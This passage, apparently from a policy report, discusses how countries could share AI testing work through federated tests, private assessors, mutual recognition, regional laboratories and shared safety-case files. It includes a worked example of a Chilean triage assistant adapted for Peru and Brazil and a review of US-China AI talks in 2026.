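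AICE Africa, an AI research organisation based in Kenya, had to comply with Kenya's Data Protection Act and with data localisation rules elsewhere in the region when assessing AI safety, according to Dias. It turned to federated learning, in which a model learns from data that stay where they are, and to blockchain cryptography. Both were difficult and expensive to set up.

In a federated test, a hospital in Nairobi and another in Kampala could run the same test on their own computers and share only the totals. If the first finds 12 errors in 400 cases and the second finds 18 in 200, the combined error rate is 30 in 600, or 5%. The hospitals have to share the counts as well as the rates, because averaging the two rates, 3% and 9%, would give 6%.

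The hospitals keep patients' records private this way, but an outside assessor cannot read the cases that went wrong. This is a serious loss because, in the Network's first joint test, the institutes found out why their scores differed by reading the model's answers together.

Dias suggests that anonymising the data could have protected it equally well at a fraction of the cost. This may be true for some data, but a patient's age, village and rare disease can identify them without a name. The example shows that the rules can change how people test AI, but not how much they add to the cost, because the brief gives no figures for AICE's spending.

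### American law and fear of trade retaliation

A regulator may also want to know what a chatbot has told real users, but the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act may prevent this. Dias explains that the Act stops companies from giving personal communications to foreign authorities, even in anonymised form, unless the countries have a mutual legal assistance treaty or an agreement under another US law, the CLOUD Act. Those arrangements exist mainly for criminal investigations, so a health ministry would find them awkward to use for studying a chatbot's mistakes.

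The Act does not prevent the ministry from sending its own questions to the chatbot. The ministry can also ask patients to volunteer their conversations, although volunteers may differ from other users. The law is therefore a bigger obstacle to checks after release than to tests beforehand.

Governments may also hesitate to demand tests because they fear trade retaliation. Dias points to American tariff threats over European rules for technology companies and argues that most developing countries have less power to resist such pressure, especially if they depend on foreign aid. This is plausible, but she gives no case of a developing country that dropped an AI testing requirement after a threat. India has some bargaining power, since by the brief's figures it accounts for 16% of ChatGPT's visitors. A smaller country could start by putting test requirements in its public contracts, which would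 probably provoke less opposition than a rule for every company.

### Singapore pairs companies with private testers

Private firms can supply some of the skills that governments lack. In 2025, Singapore's IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot to develop norms for testing AI applications. It paired 17 organisations using generative AI, from ten industries, with 16 specialist testing firms from nine places, including other South-East Asian countries.

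Asenion, an assurance firm based in Canada and Sweden, was one of the testers. It worked with Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company whose AI hiring tool has customers in South-East Asia. According to Dias, international testing standards mostly reflect practice in rich Western countries, and the two companies explored how to adapt them to the region's requirements.

The pilot showed that a foreign firm can take part in this sort of adaptation. It is weaker evidence that the hiring tool is fair, because Dias reports neither its error rates nor how well it worked for applicants in each country. The organisers also found that testing whole applications was valuable and that the acceptable error rate depended heavily on what an application was used for.

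In July 2025, Singapore followed the pilot with the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a continuing programme that also covers AI agents. Other countries could pair companies with testers in the same way, but they would need an agency that can organise the work and enough companies willing to take part.

### Who checks private assessors

A private assessor usually depends on its client for payment and access. If it fails too many products, clients may go elsewhere. Accreditation can expose incompetence and some conflicts of interest, but only where suitable standards exist.

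Some of the people Dias consulted thought that international standards should emphasise professional expertise and openness about the process rather than prescribe particular methods or results. This would suit a field with so many uses. It would also give assessors a great deal of freedom, and the people recommending it were assessors themselves. But a hospital comparing two chatbots would still want both firms to have counted errors the same way.

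Dias warns that very demanding professional rules might put assessors in developing countries out of business, because many have followed unusual career paths and find it hard to get internationally recognised credentials. One alternative is to test what assessors can do. Laboratories in other fields already take proficiency tests, in which they all examine samples that an organiser has prepared. For AI, an organiser could put 20 known faults into a Tamil chatbot and count how many each assessor finds. Finding 17 would be better evidence of competence than a diploma in AI auditing.

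Governments can also choose the assessor themselves, have clients pay into a common fund, or repeat a sample of the tests. Each requires some public expertise, so governments that hire private assessors need fewer specialists of their own but still need some.

### Whether accepting foreign tests means importing foreign judgement

Critics of mutual recognition can argue that a country without its own testers would be adopting another country's judgement. Someone has to choose the test questions, decide which answers count as failures and set the acceptable failure rate. A country that receives only the final result cannot tell whether those choices suit its people or whether the foreign testers made a mistake.

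Rachel Adams, who heads the Africa-based Global Center on AI Governance, said at a UN event that a few places with the necessary resources and skills test systems "on behalf of the world" (Digital Watch, *Can we test for trust?*, 2025). She wants people with different expertise and experience of local conditions to help create the tests.

The foreign testing body may also change. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the American centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House. A regulator in Ghana that relied on the centre's published work would now have less to read and might reasonably ask who had influenced the conclusions, though this does not prove that the centre's tests are wrong.

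Defenders of recognition can reply that small countries already rely on foreign tests of aircraft and medicines, and that checking a result takes far less work than producing it. Suppose a foreign laboratory reports that a chatbot fails on 2% of questions. Local testers try 100 comparable questions and find eight failures. If the true rate were 2%, eight or more failures would occur in only about one in a thousand such tests, so the testers would have good reason to question the result.

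A small check cannot detect every problem. If the local testers found four failures, the chatbot might be twice as unreliable as the laboratory reported, but even if the true failure rate were 2%, chance would produce four or more failures about one time in seven. The testers also need to know which questions are worth asking. The critics are therefore right that recognition requires some local capacity, but a small team can do useful checks.

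### Sharing tools, laboratories and funds

Countries can reduce the cost of that team by sharing. Sharing makes the most sense for software, because it already exists. The UK's Inspect, Singapore's Project Moonshot and Anthropic's Petri are free tools that automate parts of testing, and the OECD keeps a catalogue of others. Aya, a project led by the research lab of the company Cohere, involved researchers in 119 countries and produced test material for 101 languages.

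These tools save programmers from starting from scratch, but testers still need a doctor who can tell whether an answer in Swahili is safe. A model judge that comes with a tool may work badly in that language. Training can help officials commission a test and understand the results. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, has run two-day and four-day courses for Indonesian officials, though these are too short to produce skilled testers.

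Countries could share the work of writing tests through a regional laboratory. Suppose a Swahili medical test costs $300,000 to develop, and each country then spends $20,000 checking it against its own guidelines. Five countries would pay $1.6 million in total if each developed its own test, but $400,000 if they shared one. The saving would be much smaller for tests of national law.

The evidence for regional laboratories is promising but indirect. AI Singapore has developed SEA-HELM, a set of tests for several South-East Asian languages, which shows that one institution can build tests for use in several countries. More than ten countries in southern Africa, including Mozambique, share an accreditation body called SADCAS, which offers a model for sharing expertise, although it assesses laboratories and certifiers, not chatbots. The United Nations panel suggests regional AI safety institutes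 as a way to build capacity but does not report results from one.

Pooled funding has the least evidence to support it. Dias wrote in February that the UN was launching a Global Fund for AI to help every country reach a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models. In July, the UN panel still described the fund as a proposal. Even if the fund opens, countries may spend the money on building AI systems unless some of it is reserved for testing them.

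Donors can also withdraw. When the Network began in November 2024, the US Agency for International Development had allocated $3.8 million for AI safety work in partner countries, according to SIIA, an American software industry association. The agency closed in July 2025. AI companies could also provide money and free access, but a laboratory that depends on a company's support would find it hard to publish a damaging report about that company's model. A fund with several donors and guaranteed payments over five or ten years would protect testers better than a series of small grants.

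## The case for a common framework, and the forms it could take

A common framework would require countries to do more than share laboratories and funds, since they could share both and still ignore one another's test results. The case for such a framework rests on four premises.

1. People almost everywhere use AI systems that companies in a few countries build.
2. If every country checks those systems alone, companies and governments pay for the same work many times, and countries that cannot afford it go unprotected.
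3. Testers in different countries can measure enough of a system's behaviour in the same way to share some of the work.
4. Governments would keep to an agreement once they had made one.

### Borders and duplicate costs

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, add that running an advanced model takes far less computing power than creating one, so a model can spread to many countries that could never have built it. People disagree about what should follow from this. Faveri and colleagues describe governments that want "sovereign AI", with more control over the data, models and operations inside their own territory. Such a government could accept that foreign chatbots cross its borders but still decide to build its own instead of negotiating over how to test them. Building their own may be realistic for India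 or France, but Sierra Leone will be importing AI for a long time.

Faveri and colleagues argue that the cost of overlapping rules falls hardest on small companies, because even a team of eight to ten people with good legal support struggles to work out which rules apply. Google's philanthropic arm funded their work, and Google would gain from having fewer sets of rules to follow. Faveri and colleagues give no total for the duplicated spending, so a common framework would plausibly save money, but nobody knows how much. Trager and colleagues' argument about protection seems stronger. They expect country-by-country regulation to leave some places with inadequate rules, and they think smaller or poorer states could not maintain a capable AI regulator of their own.

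The main objection is that separate regulators learn things that a single one would miss. The American judge Louis Brandeis made the classic version of this argument in 1932, when he wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory for social experiments without risk to the rest of the country. Faveri and colleagues concede part of it. They say that a body that writes its own rules complicates the overall picture but may improve on what exists, while copying existing rules entrenches them.

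Suppose five countries test the same chatbot, and any one method has a 30% chance of missing a certain fault. If all five use the same method, there is a 30% chance that they all miss it. If they use five independent methods, that chance falls to 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. But in either case, an average of 1.5 of the five countries miss the fault, and they benefit from the variety of methods only if the others tell them what they found. The objection therefore supports using different tests, but it is a poor reason to withhold the results.

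### Early agreement on poor methods

Those who doubt the third premise fear that governments will agree on bad tests and then be unable to get rid of them. The history that Faveri and colleagues review gives some support to both sides. In 1865, twenty nations agreed on common telegraph standards before incompatible systems had become entrenched. The European Union introduced its INSPIRE directive on geographical data when national mapping agencies already had their own systems. Converting them was expensive, and Greece and Italy ended up running one system for domestic use and another for the EU.

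The early internet, however, suggests that standards do better when people can revise them through use. Formal committees produced OSI, a detailed model for connecting computers, but it lost to TCP/IP, which engineers kept revising as they used it. Faveri and colleagues sensibly conclude that AI standards should come soon and remain easy to change, though committees find that advice hard to follow.

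Telegraph operators could see whether a message had arrived, but laboratories can agree on an AI test score that poorly predicts how the system performs in real use. Agreeing on one set of test questions would therefore be premature for most purposes. Governments could more safely agree on how testers record what they did, and put an expiry date on any shared test.

### Whether governments would keep their word

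International agreements often fail because no government wants to take on the burden of punishing another. Trager and colleagues propose to make punishment automatic. Each member would ban by law imports of AI products from countries that fall short of the common standards, so not enforcing the agreement would take political effort. They cite research that found treaties with a trade component were more likely to achieve their aims.

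Supporters of a common framework also raise some of the best objections to it. If a country with a very large market left, others might follow until the arrangement collapsed. Rival powers might use inspections to learn each other's technical secrets, as some states are believed to have done through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Trager and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements and restricted briefings, but they expect countries with the most advanced AI to withhold some information anyway. As a warning, Faveri and colleagues cite the shared telegraph network, which depended on trust until Britain cut Germany's undersea cables in the First World War.

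The objection about secrets is much stronger for some tests than for others. Testing whether a model could help build a weapon may require seeing how its developer trained it, while testing whether a clinic's chatbot understands Quechua requires only an account, some patients' questions and a doctor who speaks the language. Trager and colleagues likewise expect that regulators could set standards for testing bias without spreading much sensitive knowledge. Countries could exchange results of this kind even if they would never open their laboratories to each other.

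### Four possible designs

The premises do not determine how much countries would have to share. The designs below range from an international organisation that judges governments to a file that each government can read and extend.

| Design | What countries share | What each country decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying jurisdictions | Minimum rules and audits of governments | How to regulate its own companies | Says little about individual products |
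| Recognition through accreditation | Standards and trust in certifiers | Extra requirements and permission to sell | Few suitable product tests exist |
| Common tests, national thresholds | Test methods and results | The result a product must reach | Tests may not be comparable across languages |
| Shared evidence file | Claims and the evidence for them | Which claims to accept and what to add | The developer writes most of the file |

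None of them would settle the dispute over political speech, where governments disagree about what a good answer is.

### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues, a group of twelve that included two Microsoft employees, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or products. Their closest model is aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if that oversight does not meet the standards.

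For AI, a group of governments would agree on minimum rules and create an organisation to check whether each country had adopted the rules and could enforce them. In one version, a certified country would have to license the training of very large models, the companies that train them, and big data centres, such as those with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would then refuse products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell chips to those countries. A country without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor local companies.

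A certificate for the United States would show Tanzania that American regulators supervise AI companies properly, but not whether a particular chatbot gives safe advice in Swahili. This makes the plan a weak answer to the problem of contextual fit, though that is not a fault in a plan aimed mainly at dangers to public safety from the most capable models.

Enforcement would also be harder than in aviation. A regulator can keep an aircraft out of its airspace, but people can use a model on a foreign server over the internet. Countries that import nearly all their AI would suffer most from banning imports, so their threat to do so would not be very convincing. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving places on the governing board for the states with the most advanced AI industries. This might persuade powerful countries to join, but it would give importers less influence.

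### Recognition through accreditation

Faveri and colleagues propose extending the existing accreditation system to AI over about five years. Standards bodies would start by publishing tables that show how compliance with one set of rules, such as the EU's AI Act, relates to compliance with another, such as ISO/IEC 42001. Certifiers would then issue two certificates, one for the company's management system and one for the product. Accreditation bodies would check the certifiers, so that a certificate issued in Nairobi could be accepted in Ottawa. Governments and other large buyers would create demand by favouring certified systems.

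One proposal is to set a small "common backbone" of standards and leave countries free to add their own priorities, which would need no new treaty. But accreditation is of little use until suitable product tests exist, and a product certificate might do harm if a hospital skipped local tests because of it.

Speed is another difficulty. Faveri and colleagues suggest measuring success partly by whether standards bodies can publish early technical documents within 18 months of a proposal, which is slow for models that can change every week.

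### Common tests with national thresholds

Governments can share a measurement even if they disagree about what to do with it. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* similarly says that the same standardised evaluations could support voluntary rules in one country and compulsory ones in another.

Testers from several countries would first agree on the test cases, the grading and how to report results. A competent laboratory would run the test and publish the full results for each language and group. Each government would then apply its own threshold, or publish the result and let buyers decide.

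Different thresholds can be reasonable even when everyone accepts the measurements. A triage tool, which sorts patients by urgency, might have two settings, each applied to the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom need urgent care.

| | Cautious setting | Selective setting |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients missed | 2 | 8 |
| Other patients wrongly flagged | 180 | 45 |

The cautious setting catches six more urgent patients than the selective setting but raises 135 more false alarms, or about 22 for each extra patient. A country with many emergency doctors might gladly accept that. In a country with one crowded hospital for a whole region, the false alarms could delay treatment for seriously ill patients, and the health ministry might prefer the selective setting.

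This design fails if the test is harder in one language than in another, because a single threshold then means different things. It also fails if everyone relies on the common test and nobody looks for problems it doesn't cover. A small country may also struggle to insist on a strict threshold when a large trading partner wants a lenient one.

### A shared evidence file with local additions

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power used safety cases long before the new rules for self-driving cars required them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies to develop reusable templates for AI. Each template has three parts: a claim, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the assistant finds at least 90% of urgent patients". Evidence is a fact that supports the claim, such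 as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence is good enough to justify the claim.

Lee and colleagues also describe a software tool that helps developers build the file, a second tool that a government body or accredited third party uses to check it, and a registry that stores the approved versions for other agencies to consult. Countries could use the same arrangement across borders.

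1. The developer writes the common part of the file and states the conditions under which each claim holds, including the software version, the language and the kind of patient.
2. An independent assessor checks the evidence and looks for missing claims.
3. The registry gives regulators in other countries access to the checked version.
4. Each regulator accepts a claim, asks for a new test or rejects it, and adds claims that local law or custom requires.
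5. When the system or its surroundings change, the registry lists the claims that have lost their support.

The last step matters because evidence about AI goes out of date easily. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and may change without notice.

A safety case can become mere paperwork. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. An official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer has the same incentive to collect favourable evidence. The assessor therefore needs the right to run tests that the developer did not choose, and regulators need enough staff to review the safety case.

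### A triage assistant from Chile in Peru and Brazil

Suppose a Chilean company makes a triage assistant for clinics. A nurse enters the patient's symptoms, temperature and blood oxygen level, and the assistant indicates whether the patient should see a doctor at once. The company tests it on 2,000 patients in Santiago clinics, of whom 200 need urgent care. The assistant correctly flags 190 of the 200, or 95%, and wrongly flags 180 of the other 1,800. The true detection rate is probably between 91% and 97%, so the company can reasonably claim in the file that the assistant finds at least 90% of urgent patients in low-altitude Chilean clinics where nurses write in Spanish.

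The company now offers the assistant to a clinic in Puno, in the Peruvian Andes, and to one in Manaus, in the Brazilian Amazon.

Altitude would cause false alarms in Puno, which looks like the easier case because many nurses there work in Spanish. The city is about 3,800 metres above sea level, where healthy people commonly have blood oxygen levels below 90%. Suppose the assistant treats any reading under 92% as urgent, and 70% of the non-urgent patients in Puno have such readings. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them urgent, it would flag about 95 urgent patients and at least 630 others. Only 13% of its alarms would be right, compared with about half in Santiago, and the nurses would soon learn to ignore them.

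The company could lower the limit for Puno, but a lower limit might miss people with pneumonia. The company would have to measure the detection rate again as well as the false alarms. Many patients in Puno also speak Quechua or Aymara, so someone has to check how a nurse's translation affects the description of their symptoms.

In Manaus, the assistant must work in Portuguese and recognise malaria and dengue, which doctors in Santiago rarely see. The company needs new cases, and a Brazilian doctor to decide which of the patients needed urgent care.

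| Claim in the file | Puno | Manaus | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software records every recommendation | Carries over | Carries over | Medical device regulator, after a spot check |
| It does not reveal other patients' records | Carries over for Spanish | Repeat in Portuguese | Medical device regulator |
| It finds at least 90% of urgent patients | Repeat at high altitude | Repeat with local diseases | Medical device regulator |
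| Its advice follows national guidelines | New | New | Health ministry |
| Patients' data may go to servers in Chile | New | New | Data protection authority |
| Nurses notice alarms and a doctor can respond | Repeat in the clinic | Repeat in the clinic | Clinic director |

The evidence carries over only for the version of the software that was tested. The file should also list known faults, even if no Chilean rule requires it.

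Local tests don't have to put patients at risk. The clinic in Puno can run the assistant with its advice hidden from the nurses, and have doctors judge afterwards who needed urgent care. At 40 patients a day, it would take 50 days to reach 2,000 patients. A shorter test might be inconclusive. If the assistant found 95 of 100 urgent patients, the true rate could still be as low as 89%, which is below the claim. Several clinics at similar altitudes could pool their cases and finish sooner.

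Whatever the Chilean file contains, lawyers in Peru and Brazil would have to establish whether the assistant counts as a medical device, whether a nurse may send a patient home on its advice, and who pays if that advice is wrong. Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of decisions that a computer makes alone. A Brazilian lawyer would have to determine whether that right applies when a nurse makes the final decision but nearly always follows the assistant.

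The regulators may reach different conclusions. Peru might approve the assistant with a lower oxygen limit while Brazil waits for more malaria cases, and neither decision would bind Chile. But Chile's regulator would still want to read the Peruvian results, because the Santiago tests did not cover Chile's high-altitude clinics, in towns such as Putre. Defenders of regulatory variety hope that countries will learn from each other in this way, and the registry makes the results available to everyone.

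If the company replaces the underlying language model, the existing evidence no longer supports the claims about detection and privacy in any of the three countries. The decision about servers in Chile still stands unless the data now go somewhere else. The company can rerun the stored cases from Santiago, Puno and Manaus before it releases the update, while the clinics continue to use the old version. It will still need cases from some new patients, since a model that has seen the stored cases may do better on them than it would in practice.

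### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China would matter most to any binding agreement, and their governments spoke about AI more in 2026 than in earlier years. After President Trump visited China in May, the two sides agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). When President Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold the next round of the dialogue in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

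The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xiong does not say whether the November round of the dialogue took place. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism.

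On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States would resist attempts to control AI. *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" efforts. The difference matters because a country that opposes only global rules could still adopt strict national ones. In either case, the United States is very unlikely for now to join an organisation that certifies countries.

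Trade policy supports the same conclusion. Washington tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said this would test the improvement in relations. Trager and colleagues wanted chip exports to depend on whether a country met common safety standards. But a government that already restricts chip exports to a rival has little reason to let an international body decide who can buy them.

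The incident channel is more promising, though narrow. The two governments could use it to warn each other about a dangerous failure without opening their laboratories. Neither has said it would share such warnings with other countries, and they probably do not intend the channel for incidents like a mistranslated prescription in Ethiopia.

### Voluntary tests and European delays

The United States opposes global AI rules, but not testing. In June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for the government to test certain advanced models. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already made voluntary testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. China has founded an AI cooperation organisation, and Xi called in July for shared rules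 and technical standards. Both governments could therefore support common test methods without changing their stated positions, as long as each could still decide what to require.

When testing is voluntary, a company can decline, or agree only to tests for the dangers that worry the US government. The American agreements mainly cover the most capable models, and they give a clinic in Manaus no right to see the results.

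The European Union has gone furthest towards compulsory checks, but its technical standards were late, so the European Commission proposed postponing most rules for high-risk systems by up to two years. A wider group of countries, without the EU's shared law and courts, would probably need longer to reach an agreement, especially if it also wanted tests in many languages.

The delay also weakens the EU's influence over other countries' rules. Governments that might have copied a working European system have less to copy, and companies can argue that even Europe found the rules impractical. But if the delay leads to better tests, it would help other countries more than poor tests delivered on time.

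Accreditation bodies and regulators can make progress without the leaders of the great powers. Medical device regulators are perhaps the best placed to try a shared evidence file, because five of them already rely on a single audit of each manufacturer and know what kind of product they are assessing. Health ministries could also ask for the file when they buy AI systems. If the ministries of Chile, Peru and Brazil all required it before buying a triage assistant, a company would have to prepare the common part only once, and it would find three customers harder to refuse than one. But their contracts would not cover a free chatbot that a patient in Puno uses at home.
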